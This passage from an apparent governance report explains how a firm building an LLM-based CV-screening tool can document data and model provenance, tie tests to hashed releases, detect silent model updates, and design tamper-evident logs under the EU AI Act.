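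Even a correct label may not be enough, because permissive licences usually require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models with permissive labels. By contrast, 74.2% of the applications on GitHub had both the text and the notice, probably because software developers have had decades of practice and tools that check for them.

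The screening firm should therefore save the licence text itself with each dataset, along with the date and the page it came from. For CVs, it needs more than a licence or a note that they were "licensed from an agency". The agency may own its database, but the people in it have separate rights under data protection law. The AI Act also requires the firm to consider why the personal data was originally collected.

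### Family trees of models

A model can also be derived from another model, and developers often don't say which. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face named a parent. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the site's field for this is optional and that nobody verifies it. Even fewer models declare their training datasets, only 7.1% according to *Don't Trust the Label*. The 39% in the component lists is higher at least partly because that study excluded models with 100 or fewer downloads.

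When a model's parent is known, information often changes or becomes less detailed between generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models and found that the licence changed in about 15% of parent–child pairs, usually to a less restrictive one. A parent's model card was on average about twice as long as its child's. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) covers 908,449 models with a known parent or child. Of these, 55% had a licence risk or conflicting licence information, and many licences disappeared in the first generation.

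Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that models with disclosed, available training data accounted for 79.3% of model downloads in 2022 but 39% in 2025. They also describe a growing layer of intermediaries who compress, adapt or repackage other developers' models. A firm that downloads one of these versions may have to trace it through several companies or people it doesn't know to reach the original developer.

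Researchers can recover some of the missing links from the models themselves. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they still resemble the parent model's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares samples of the weights. In a small test on 15 models, it correctly identified all 13 parents with no false positives. The tool cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, because this leaves no trace in the weights. It also needs access to the weights, so the screening firm could not use it on a hosted model.

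Software can also guess missing labels. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) predicts fields such as the licence and how a developer adapted the parent model, with up to 98.9% accuracy. Such predictions are useful for deciding which models to investigate, but they should not go into an evidence list as facts, because a predicted licence does not grant permission to use a model.

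### Scraped, synthetic and labelled data

"Public web" does not adequately describe where scraped data came from. *Don't Trust the Label* gives the example of Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library that circulated under a permissive software licence until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court accepted training as fair use but rejected that defence for the pirated copies the company had obtained and kept. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026. How a company obtained its data can therefore matter separately from how it used the data.

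Scraping can also hide the real source. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined a large collection of public code that was meant to exclude restrictive licences. Even the smaller version of the collection contained hundreds of thousands of files that originated in projects with such licences, because programmers had copied code between projects. Job boards, agencies and data brokers pass CVs to one another in a similar way. For the job board's 3,000 CVs, the firm should record the web addresses, the collection date, the site's terms on that day, and whether the board got the CVs from the applicants themselves. If the firm can't tell whether they came from the applicants, it should leave those CVs out.

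Synthetic data needs a record of its origin too. For the 2,000 invented CVs, the record should list the model and version that wrote them, the instructions, the examples, the date, and any later filtering. It should include the examples because they caused the leak into M2, and the model because its provider may restrict what customers do with its output. In 2023 Mahari and colleagues cited WizardCoder, a coding model licensed for commercial use even though its developers had trained it on output from OpenAI's models, apparently against OpenAI's terms. Training on another model's output, known as distillation, leaves no trace in the weights, so a firm that doesn't record it at the time may never be able to reconstruct it.

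PROV's idea of delegation is helpful when people outside the firm label data, because it treats the contractor as acting on the firm's behalf while the firm keeps some of the responsibility. In the CV example, the contractor's staff marked each of the 8,000 agency CVs as suitable or unsuitable. The firm should keep the written guidelines they followed, the dates, and each person's labels under a code instead of a name. When two people disagree, it should keep both answers, since the final label alone doesn't show that the judgement was difficult.

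Suppose ten people produced 16,000 labels, two for each CV, and one of them marked down everyone with a gap in employment. The codes let the firm find that person's 1,600 labels and have someone redo them, which would take 80 hours at three minutes each, instead of the 800 hours needed to redo all 16,000. The graph also shows that the bad labels went from D1 into D2 and D3, and so into both models.

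### What the firm can say about a hosted model

The host's model is the largest item in the graph and the one the firm knows least about. The firm can't fill this gap, but it should show it by recording, for each fact, whether the firm observed it, the host stated or promised it, or it is unknown.

| Fact about the host's model | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model version of 10 January 2028 | Observed in every response |
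| Type and origin of training data | Host's description, with a copy of the document and its date | Stated by the host |
| Use of the firm's CVs to train other models | Not allowed, under clause 9 of the agreement | Promised by the host |
| Whether the training data included the test CVs | Firm asked on 3 February 2028; host declined to answer | Unknown |
| Whether the host trained on another model's output | Firm asked on 3 February 2028; no reply | Unknown |

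PROV supports this kind of record because it can group statements into a bundle and give the bundle its own provenance. A reader can then see that the host supplied a description of the training data, and when. SPDX distinguishes "none" from "no assertion". The firm should choose "no assertion" for the host's datasets, since "none" would be false.

The firm can truthfully tell its customers that it knows the source of every CV it used for fine-tuning, but that it doesn't know whether the host had already trained its model on the test CVs. It shouldn't say that the tool "contains no scraped data", because the host may well have scraped some.

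The firm can still make a hidden overlap less likely. If E1 contains only unpublished CVs that the employer received after the host finished collecting its training data, the host's original model can't have learned from them. The test lead would need to ask the host for its cut-off date, and ask again each time the host released a new version.

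## Showing that the tested system is the one in use

A clean test set is useful only if the test lead runs it on the system that will score applicants. Release 4.2 of the screening tool passed its test on 14 February 2028, when 40 of 1,000 suitable CVs scored below 60. The employer can rely on that 4% error rate only if nothing that affects scores changed between the test and the day in March when the tool scored the applicant. One extra sentence in the language model's instructions could double the error rate without recruiters seeing any difference on screen.

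### The full configuration

Conventional software mostly does what its code specifies, so a hash of the code is enough to identify it. A tool built on a language model also depends on things outside the code. Its full configuration is everything that fixes its behaviour: code, model version, instructions, tools, retrieval sources (files or databases the system looks things up in) and runtime settings. For the screening tool, the list might look like this:

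| Part | In release 4.2 | How the firm identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Text extraction, replacement of employment dates, request to the model | Hash |
| Software libraries | PDF reader and others | Hash of the list of exact versions |
| Model | Host's version of 10 January 2028 | Name only |
| Instructions | Screening instructions, v7 | Hash |
| Tools the model can use | None | The entry "none" |
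| Retrieval sources | Table of equivalent foreign qualifications | Hash |
| Runtime settings | Randomness, maximum length of CV text | Hash of the settings file |

The settings are easy to overlook. If someone lowers the maximum CV length from six pages to three, the model no longer receives the second half of a six-page CV. Experienced applicants may then score lower, although nobody has changed the model or the instructions.

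According to Azarang, none of this extra work is necessary if the model version is fixed, the instructions are stored with the code, the tools never change and the system retrieves nothing while it runs. A hash of the code then covers everything. The screening firm can get close to that by moving its instructions, settings and qualifications table into the code repository, though the hash would still not cover the model.

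### Names drift and hashes do not

A name, unlike a hash, can stay the same while the thing it refers to changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes such drift at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. For nineteen months, customers could request a model called "deepseek-chat", while the company changed the model behind that name across ten documented releases. DeepSeek announced the changes, but a customer whose test report listed only "deepseek-chat" could not have told from the name which model it had tested.

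Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer model at any time. Many providers also sell snapshots, which they promise not to change. A firm should always request a snapshot, but it still has to trust the provider to keep that promise.

Names are unreliable for downloadable models too, although one widely repeated statistic overstates what researchers have measured. Azarang cites *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that 40.87% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. The paper's abstract says this, but its results don't support it. The researchers counted 1,282,874 file changes across 52,227 language models, of which 524,419 (40.9%) affected weight files. The percentage is therefore the share of all file changes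 that involved weights, not the share of weight changes that went unmentioned.

The same results still give grounds for concern. Only 3,471 of the models had a version number in their name, compared with those 524,419 weight changes. If every change created a new version, names would have marked fewer than 1% of versions. The true share is higher, because one update to a large model can change several files and some changes may not affect behaviour. Ajibode and colleagues also found no significant difference between the kinds of change in major versions (v1, v2) and minor ones (v1.1, v1.2), so even developers who use version numbers seem to assign them rather arbitrarily. A firm that downloads a model should therefore record the hash of the weight files it tested.

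### The release procedure

The screening firm could tie its tests to its releases in six steps:

1. **Freeze.** The platform engineer copies every part of the configuration into a read-only folder. Any later edit starts a new release.
2. **Hash.** A script writes a manifest, a text file that gives the hash of each part, or the version name in the case of the host's model. It then hashes the manifest itself. Changing any listed part changes this release hash, so people can cite one short code instead of the whole list. The script has to list the parts in a fixed order, because the same parts in another order would give a different hash.
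3. **Test.** The test lead installs the tool from the frozen folder, instead of testing an engineer's working copy.
4. **Attach the result.** The test software produces an attestation, a signed statement that ties a fact to the hash of a particular artefact. Here it ties the test result to the release hash. It should also give the hash of the test set, or nobody will know later which 1,000 CVs the tool passed on.
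5. **Approve.** The head of product signs a record that gives the release hash, the attestations they read, the decision, any reservations and the time. "4.2 is fine to ship" would not be enough, since 4.2 is only a name.
6. **Compare.** Just before the release goes live, a script recalculates the hash from the files on the live server and compares it with the hash in the approval. It also sends the host a trial CV and checks the model version in the response. If either differs, the script stops the release.

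The script should also check that the approval came after the test. Azarang found no existing framework that compares the two times.

Somebody could still edit the instructions on the live server later, so the tool should repeat the comparison whenever it loads them. The firm will be most tempted to skip the procedure when something is broken and customers are waiting. Going back to the previous release is usually safer than rushing out an untested fix, because that release has already been tested and its hash approved. Going back works only while the host still offers the model version that release used.

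### What may differ between environments

The live server cannot match the test server in every detail because, for example, it has different passwords and sends its logs somewhere else. If the script required everything to match, it would block every release, and engineers would soon switch it off. Azarang therefore divides the configuration in advance into parts that must match and parts that may differ. The script blocks the release if it finds a mismatch in the first group, but only reports differences in the second.

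His list of parts that must match includes the code, libraries, instructions, interfaces between components, the model and its location, and the safety filter rules. For the screening tool, the server's address, passwords, log destination and number of parallel servers may differ.

Including the model's location is useful because the same model can behave differently through another supplier. Abraham and Bucknall point out that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. If the firm tested through one service and sold through the other, the filter might block a CV that mentions, say, work with victims of violence.

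The score threshold doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the employer sets it and may change it. If the firm has tested thresholds from 50 to 70, the script can accept and record any value in that range and block any value outside it. Moving a setting from "must match" to "may differ" should require the test lead's agreement. Otherwise, an engineer could get a blocked release through by reclassifying the setting that blocked it.

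### When "v7" changes after the test

Suppose the firm skips the last step and relies on labels. After the test, a customer complains that too many applicants score above 60. An engineer adds one sentence to the instructions, telling the model to give 60 or more only if the CV clearly meets every requirement in the job description. The change seems minor, so the engineer leaves the label at "v7".

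| Date in 2028 | Event | Label | Hash of the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | Test lead runs the 1,000 CVs | v7 | 3f9a… |
| 15 February | Test lead signs report TR-112 | v7 | 3f9a… |
| 16 February | Engineer adds the sentence | v7 | c41e… |
| 17 February | Head of product approves release 4.2, citing TR-112 | v7 | 3f9a… |
| 18 February | Release 4.2 goes live | v7 | c41e… |
| 9 March | Tool scores the applicant | v7 | c41e… |

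Anyone who reads only the labels will conclude that the tool in use was the one that passed. A hash of the code might not reveal the change either, because many firms keep instructions in a separate database so that they can edit them without a new build. To find the mismatch, somebody has to compare the instruction hash in the approval with the one from the live server. A script would have made that comparison on 18 February. If the firm stored both hashes but never compared them, it could still find the mismatch in September, when the applicant complains.

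If the firm stored no hashes, it would have to rely on the history of the instructions file. A version control system, which keeps every earlier version of a file, would show who added the sentence and when. But if engineers typed the instructions into a web form that overwrote the old text, the tested version might no longer exist.

To measure the harm the edit did, the test lead can run the same 1,000 CVs with both sets of instructions. Suppose all 1,000 CVs are suitable, and 90 score below the threshold of 60 with the edited instructions, compared with 40 with the original ones. If one in ten of the employer's 40,000 monthly applicants is suitable, the edit pushes about 200 more suitable applicants below the threshold each month.

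The firm can also score the applicant's own CV 20 times with each version of the instructions. If the CV averages 63 with the tested instructions and 57 with the edited ones, the edit is probably why she didn't get an interview. These tests are possible only if the host still offers the January model in September. If the host has withdrawn it, the firm can prove that the instructions changed but can only estimate the effect.

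### What SLSA, in-toto and model signing add

The procedure so far assumes that nobody falsifies the records. A digital signature makes falsifying them harder. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved the text and that nobody has altered it since.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) applies this to building software. It sets levels of protection for the system that turns source code into a finished package, and calls for a signed record of what that system built and from which source. in-toto covers more of the process. A project lists the steps its software must go through and who may perform each one, and in-toto checks the signed records of those steps against that list. Model signing applies the same approach to weights. A developer signs a hash of the weights, and anyone who downloads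 the model can check their copy against it. According to Azarang, the chip company NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue and supplies a list of software components for each.

With these tools, the screening firm could detect whether an intruder had swapped the package between the build and the live server. The tools would not necessarily stop the edited "v7". If the instructions were in the package, SLSA's record would correctly show that it was built from source containing the extra sentence, but not whether the February test covered that sentence.

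in-toto could require a test step before release, but the firm has to decide what the test should contain, and in-toto's documentation says that judging whether a project's list of steps is sound is not its role. A signature also does not show that a model is accurate or fair. Model signing is no help at all with a hosted model, since the firm never receives the weights.

### What release software records by default

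Many firms will keep only the records their software makes automatically. Azarang surveyed the records that 47 platforms make. Twenty were general delivery platforms, such as GitHub Actions, which build, test and release software. The other 27 host models or AI agents, or manage their development. For each of four kinds of record, he graded whether the platform made it by default, as an option, or not at all, which gave 188 grades. He graded named versions of the configuration separately.

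| Record | Delivery platforms (20): default | Delivery platforms: optional | Model and agent platforms (27): default | Model and agent platforms: optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the released file or model | 5 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Who approved the release, and when | 13 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Provenance | 0 | 6 | 11 | 3 |
| Hash of the full configuration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Named version of the configuration | Not reported | Not reported | 16 | 2 |

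No platform hashed the full configuration by default, but 16 of the 27 model and agent platforms saved all or most of it as a numbered or named version that users cannot edit. This is an improvement on a label like "v7", which an engineer can leave unchanged when the configuration changes. However, a fixed version may still refer to things that can change. On Google's Vertex AI, for example, a saved version stores the addresses of some files, not their contents. On Vercel, a separate routing rule can change which model answers without creating a new version.

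Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, came closest. It hashes the weights together with the system instructions and parameters, but the hash leaves out the settings of the surrounding service.

Approval records were much more common on delivery platforms. The best, on Google's Cloud Build, shows who approved a release, when, what they decided and any comment. Fourteen of the 27 model and agent platforms had no approval record, usually because anyone who could deploy a version could do so without approval. A firm that releases its instructions through such a platform would need to record approvals somewhere else.

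These results come from a single-author preprint in which Anthropic's model Claude did the grading. Claude graded every item twice, the second time without seeing the first grades, and Azarang settled the differences. The two rounds agreed on 150 of the 188 grades, but both could easily contain the same misreading because they used the same family of models. Claude was also grading its own developer's platform.

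In the first round, four platforms counted as hashing the full configuration by default. In the second, none did. Azarang adopted the stricter reading in each case because the hashes covered only part of the configuration. The main result, that no platform hashes the full configuration by default, therefore depends on how strictly one defines "full". The stricter reading seems right for assurance, since a hash that omits the settings would not reveal a change to them.

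The survey also covers only what companies document, and their platforms may record more or less than that. Some details will date quickly. For example, OpenAI had scheduled its service for versioning instructions to close on 30 November 2026 and was directing customers to keep those records themselves. Azarang plans to repeat the survey by February 2027.

### Do firms deliver the checks they declare?

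Azarang's second study tested whether published releases include the evidence that their release process is supposed to produce. He examined 30 public GitHub projects, 15 that had documented their use of SLSA or other attestation tools and 15 popular ones with frequent releases. For each, he compared the checks in the release instructions with the hashes, signed statements and approvals that an outsider could find.

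The 15 projects with attestation tools were chosen because they all declared that they tied a verification to the hash of what they released. Only seven had releases that the study could check, and five of those delivered what they had declared. The other two published files with hashes, but the study found no signed statement for them. Of the remaining eight, seven had published only source code on GitHub. Their finished packages were on other public sites that the study did not examine, so the evidence may well exist there.

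The headline figure depends on a rule that Azarang changed after grading. He first counted projects without finished files on GitHub as falling short. After an outside check, he reclassified nine grades across the two groups as undetermined. The change makes sense, because you can't tell from a missing file whether a signature exists. But it also raises the result from 33% (five of 15) to 71% (five of seven). He discloses the change and reports both figures, and both rounds of grading had identified the same five projects before the change. For these projects, the paper describes the grading process only as AI-assisted.

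A sample of seven is too small to say how often firms keep such promises. The study also measured ordinary software packages, not the instructions or model versions of AI systems, for which the necessary records mostly don't exist. Its most useful lesson for the screening firm is that if the approval and the release are recorded in different systems, both records should contain the release hash, so that an outsider can match them without help.

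### Hosted models that change without notice

The firm depends on the host's version names, so it needs to know how far it can trust them. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers that sell access to their own models and seven companies that host models from several developers. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, and all nine offered model names with a version or date, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published evaluation.

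Even version names can leave it unclear whether the tested system is the one in use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gave results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers could request "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report did not specify which dated version was tested. Anthropic came closest to showing the match by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

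Better identification is technically possible. Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A customer can record the hash with a test result and request the same version later, but still has to trust Replicate to run it.

One person did all the scoring for this study, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The study measured what companies disclose, so a low score does not show that a company secretly changed anything. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports what looks like a real case of an undisclosed change. In October 2025 the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science an average score of 33.2, with individual scores from 10 to 92. Two weeks later the average was 71.0 and the scores barely varied, although xAI had documented no new version. Developers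 who called the model directly got an average of 24.8 both times. A change to the web version's hidden instructions is the likely explanation, but xAI published nothing to confirm it. A firm should therefore test a model through the same route its product uses.

The screening firm can also watch for changes itself. *You've Changed* (2025) describes a method that detects a change of model from the generated text, though not its cause. For this tool, a simpler check would be to score the same 100 invented CVs every night and compare the averages. If a CV's score typically varies by about three points between runs (one standard deviation), the average of 100 varies by about 0.3, and the difference between two nights' averages by about 0.4. A difference of more than 1.3 points would then happen by chance about once a year. The average can hide changes that cancel out, so the firm should also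 count how many CVs cross the threshold.

It should check its contract before starting. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restricted benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to compete. Those clauses are probably not meant to stop a company from testing its own product, but a sentence in the written agreement with the host allowing such tests would remove the doubt.

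### When a change becomes a substantial modification

Every change to the configuration needs a new hash, but only some changes need a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under the Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. The law then treats the result as a new system. According to *Article 43.4*, myctrl.tools' copy of the relevant paragraph, the modified system needs a new assessment even if the current deployer keeps using it. The 2026 amendment, published on the EU's law portal EUR-Lex, did not change the definition or the rule.

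The Act does not say how large an effect on compliance has to be to count. *Recital 128*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, sets a lower threshold by referring to any change that "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system as an example. Read literally, that wording could cover almost any update. The EU's general guidance on product rules is less strict and treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

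CERRE applies these questions to a CV-screening system much like this one. An employer that extended the system to internal promotions, fed it performance reviews and added video analysis would probably be making a substantial modification. CERRE does not settle whether several smaller changes would count, including a lower cut-off, retraining on more recent applications and a newer underlying model. Companies including Apple and Microsoft supported the series, and sellers of AI systems would gain from a narrow definition of substantial modification, but the Act's text does not settle these cases either.

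For the screening tool, the likely answers are:

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions, with no effect on test scores | No | Compliance is unaffected |
| The extra sentence in "v7" | Probably | Unplanned, and the share of suitable CVs below 60 rises from 4% to 9% |
| A new model version that stays within limits the firm set and assessed in advance | Probably not | The firm planned for it |
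| A new model version with no such plan, and noticeably different accuracy | Probably | Unplanned, and it affects a declared result |

The firm therefore benefits from planning for model changes before the first sale. It could state in its technical documentation that it will adopt a newer version from the host only if no more than 5% of the 1,000 suitable CVs score below 60, with a similar limit for applicants who have employment gaps. A plan that allowed "any future model" would probably not count, since nobody could have assessed it.

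Overall percentages can also hide a change. Two versions might each put 40 suitable CVs below the threshold, but not the same 40. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, discusses comparing answers one by one to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. The method is meant for models, not high-risk systems, but the firm could adapt it by limiting how many CVs may move from one side of the threshold to the other between versions.

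When a change calls for a new assessment, the EU's product guidance does not require providers to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, according to CERRE. For the edited "v7", the firm would rerun its accuracy and bias tests but could keep its evidence on, say, how the tool stores CVs.

An undisclosed change by the host is harder to classify. The Act's definition does not depend on who makes the change, so an update could in theory turn the screening tool into a new system without the firm knowing. The rule that a modifier becomes the provider would then make the host responsible for a recruitment tool it has never seen. The AI Office's planned guidelines could settle this. Until then, if the nightly check shows a lasting shift, the firm should put the tool through the same tests and approval as a new release.

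## Logging the system in use

Release records can show which version of the tool the firm approved, but finding out what that version did with one applicant's CV on 9 March 2028 requires a log from that day.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. For most systems, the Act does not list what a log must contain, so the provider has to decide what to record based on those purposes.

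The exception is remote biometric identification, recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. These systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act generally requires two people to verify each match separately, so the log should identify both. Because the minimum covers only inputs that matched, a log that goes no further would help someone the system wrongly identified but would not show that the system had missed a wanted person.

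According to the AI Act Service Desk, police who use such a system after the event to search for a suspect need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, except for the initial identification of a potential suspect. They must document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to that use, which presumably includes any in the logs.

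Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs they each control for at least six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws can change it. Financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

In the screening example, the firm's servers hold the scores, but the employer's recruitment software may hold the record of who opened which application. Neither log alone would show both that the applicant scored 57 and that nobody read her CV, so the two companies should use the same application number in both logs. If the firm holds all the logs, the employer may have none to keep under Article 26(6), but it still has to monitor the tool, so the contract should give it access to them.

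IAPP lists proof of log retention among the gaps that small deployers will miss. A "delete after 12 months" setting is weak proof, because the log may have stopped recording in week three. Opening an entry from 11 months ago is much stronger proof.

### Two unfinished standards

Two standards are meant to fill in the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the international technical specification, and CEN's prEN 18229-1 connects it to the AI Act (Smith, 2026, *Two standards, one architecture*).

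Neither was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. CEN sent its draft out for comment on 28 May, and the catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the forecast publication date, six months before the high-risk duties start to apply to recruitment tools. CEN has missed earlier deadlines, so the standard may be published later.

ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is further along. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, and an undated catalogue entry still lists it at that stage. The German project to adopt CEN's version already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", so the standard may be close to publication or already published. The European catalogue forecasts June 2027 for the European edition.

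CEN's draft starts from harm, which includes interference with fundamental rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one that exposes people to it. If the model penalises employment gaps, that is a hazard, and the hazardous situation arises when someone with a gap applies. The provider must choose events to log that would help it analyse such situations, spot potential substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and support the deployer's monitoring.

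The draft also requires the provider to decide how much traceability the system needs by answering a table of questions about each hazardous situation. The first question is whether the harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

A missed interview is hard to reverse once the employer has filled the job, so deleting the applicant's log at the six-month minimum could satisfy the Act but fail CEN's test. The firm could set the retention period based on how long past complaints took to arrive. If 95% of complaints arrive within nine months of the score, keeping logs for 12 months leaves time to investigate most of them.

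CEN's draft calls for the provider to keep reassessing which events it logs. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, also in CEN's catalogue, gives a sensible reason for this: developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. It bases the choice of events on risk, and its log entries can include a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level.

Some of its minor-sounding requirements could decide a complaint. Someone reading the log should be able to work out the time zone of every timestamp, since an application that arrives at 23:30 in London has missed a midnight deadline in Berlin. The technical documentation must also specify what the system does when logging fails, for instance because the storage is full. In that case, the CV tool should stop scoring and queue the applications, because delaying them for an hour does less damage than scoring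 them with no log to explain the results.

*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association VDE, covers the draft's later clauses. Logs must capture errors and what the system did next, such as retrying or switching to a fallback. So if the first request to the language model's host times out and the second succeeds, the log should contain both, because the model may have scored the same CV twice. The draft also calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs.

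### From hazardous situations to log entries

The engineering guide *Record-Keeping* gives a procedure for applying Article 12. The provider sets out the system's purpose, conditions of use and planned changes, then identifies situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification. For each situation, engineers check whether an existing log would capture it. If not, they define a new event to log and weigh the benefits of logging it against the drawbacks.

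For the screening tool, this might produce six events for each application:

| Hazardous situation | Event to log | Fields that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer uses the tool to choose staff for redundancy | Application arrives | Job reference, declared purpose |
| PDF reader drops pages from a CV | Text extraction finishes | Pages in the file, pages read, number of characters |
| An untested version scores applicants | Model returns a score | Configuration hash, host's model version |
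| Employer moves the threshold outside the tested range | Tool applies the threshold | Threshold, who set it, when |
| Low-scoring applicants go unread | Closing date passes | Whether anyone opened the application |
| Recruiters reject people without reading their CVs | Employer records its decision | Decision, recruiter's code, time the CV was open |

The fifth event is easy to forget because most software logs clicks. An unread application creates no log entry unless an engineer makes the closing date trigger one.

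The next step is to fix the fields. The applicant's scoring entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 March 2028, 10:42:07, Central European Time |
| Event | Score returned, first attempt |
| Application | A-18852 |
| Input reference | Hash of the text extracted from her CV |
| Configuration | Hash of the configuration running at that moment |
| Model version | 10 January 2028, copied from the host's response |
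| Output | 57, with the explanation shown to recruiters |
| Human action | None yet; later entries use the same application number |

The tool must calculate the configuration hash from the configuration that is running. If it copies the hash from the approval record, every entry will match the approved version, even after an engineer edits the instructions. The entry should include the model's explanation because a recruiter may have relied on it. The explanation does not prove why the model gave 57, since a language model can write a plausible reason that had little to do with the score.

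Once the log is protected and has a retention period, somebody who did not build it should try to reconstruct past decisions. Each month they could pick 20 applications, some close to their deletion date, and establish which version ran, what text it received, what score it gave and what people did next. They could also rescore the same text with the same configuration. The tool's scores vary by about three points between runs, so a new score of 59 would be consistent with an original score of 57. An average of 71 over several runs would suggest that something outside the log had affected the original score.

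Even if all 20 succeed, the failure rate across applications could still be as high as about 14% (one-sided 95% confidence limit). A script should therefore check that every application has its six entries, while people test whether the entries make sense.

### Storage is the easy part

We assume each event takes 1.5 kilobytes (kB) and each CV file 300 kB. The table also includes a possible later version of the tool, an agent that takes 50 steps per application and logs 8 kB per step.

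| What the firm keeps | Calculation for one month | One month | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six events per application | 40,000 × 6 × 1.5 kB | 360 MB | 4.3 GB |
| CV files | 40,000 × 300 kB | 12 GB | 144 GB |
| Agent's steps | 40,000 × 50 × 8 kB | 16 GB | 192 GB |

Storing a year of all three would cost about $10 a month at three US cents per gigabyte per month, a fairly ordinary price for cloud storage. Software that makes logs searchable costs more, but even a firm of 60 people would not need to delete logs to save money on storage.

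Privacy is a much tighter limit. A year of CVs comes from 480,000 applications and includes names, addresses, work histories and sometimes details of illness or trade union membership. An intruder who reached the log would get all of it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to hold only the personal data it needs, for only as long as it needs it. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, although it may keep what it needs for legal duties or legal claims.

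The firm can therefore probably refuse to erase a log entry that the AI Act requires it to keep, but that does not entitle it to keep the whole CV in case it proves useful. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules.

*Record-Keeping* advises that if another law such as the GDPR also applies, the deployer should keep logs for the longer of the two periods. That works when the other law sets a minimum period. But the GDPR mostly limits how long personal data may be kept, so an employer that followed this advice without checking could keep the data unlawfully.

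The best way to reduce the conflict is to leave the CV out of the log. The firm can record a hash of the extracted text and let the employer keep the file. When the applicant complains, she can send her CV again, and the firm can extract the text and compare the hashes. If they match, the firm can rescore the same text the tool scored in March. Hashing the text is better than hashing the file because saving a document again often changes the file without changing the words.

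If the employer has deleted the CV and the applicant has since edited hers, nobody can recover the original from the hash. The hash is probably still personal data, since anyone with a copy of the CV could hash it and find her entry. But the log would no longer expose the contents of 480,000 CVs to an intruder.

The explanation field needs similar care. A model might write that a candidate "has not worked since her cancer treatment", which would put health data into a log that engineers read every day. The firm could restrict access to the explanations and instruct the model not to mention health or family circumstances. It could also replace names with codes and store the key separately. When somebody complains, the firm should copy that person's entries to a protected folder and let everyone else's expire on schedule.

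### Making tampering visible

An engineer who wanted to hide the edited instructions could change the hashes in the log. Restricting write access makes this harder, but someone usually has to administer the system and so keeps that access. Tamper-evident logs let another person detect such a change, though they do not prevent it.

The simplest method is a hash chain. The software computes a hash from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

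hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Changing the applicant's entry would change its hash and every later hash in the chain. But somebody with full control of the log could recalculate the whole chain, so the firm should send the latest hash to the employer each night. If the engineer then rewrote the log, its hashes would no longer match the employer's copy.

To check one old entry against that latest hash, the employer would have to process every later entry. A Merkle tree is faster. The software hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Anyone who holds the root can check a single entry with one neighbouring hash from each level. With 240,000 entries a month, the check takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes with 32-byte hashes. The applicant's lawyer could confirm that the applicant's entry was in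 the March log without seeing anybody else's.

Neither method proves that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If the engineer had altered the logging software on 16 February so that it always wrote the approved hash, the chain would preserve thousands of false entries. An application that the tool scored without logging would leave no broken link, because no entry for it was ever in the chain.

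Checking that a log is complete requires a count from outside the log. Suppose the employer sent 40,000 applications in March and the host billed the firm for 40,000 requests, but the log contains only 39,960 scores. Forty scores are missing, even if the chain looks intact. The firm can run this comparison monthly, allowing for retries, which add requests without adding applications.

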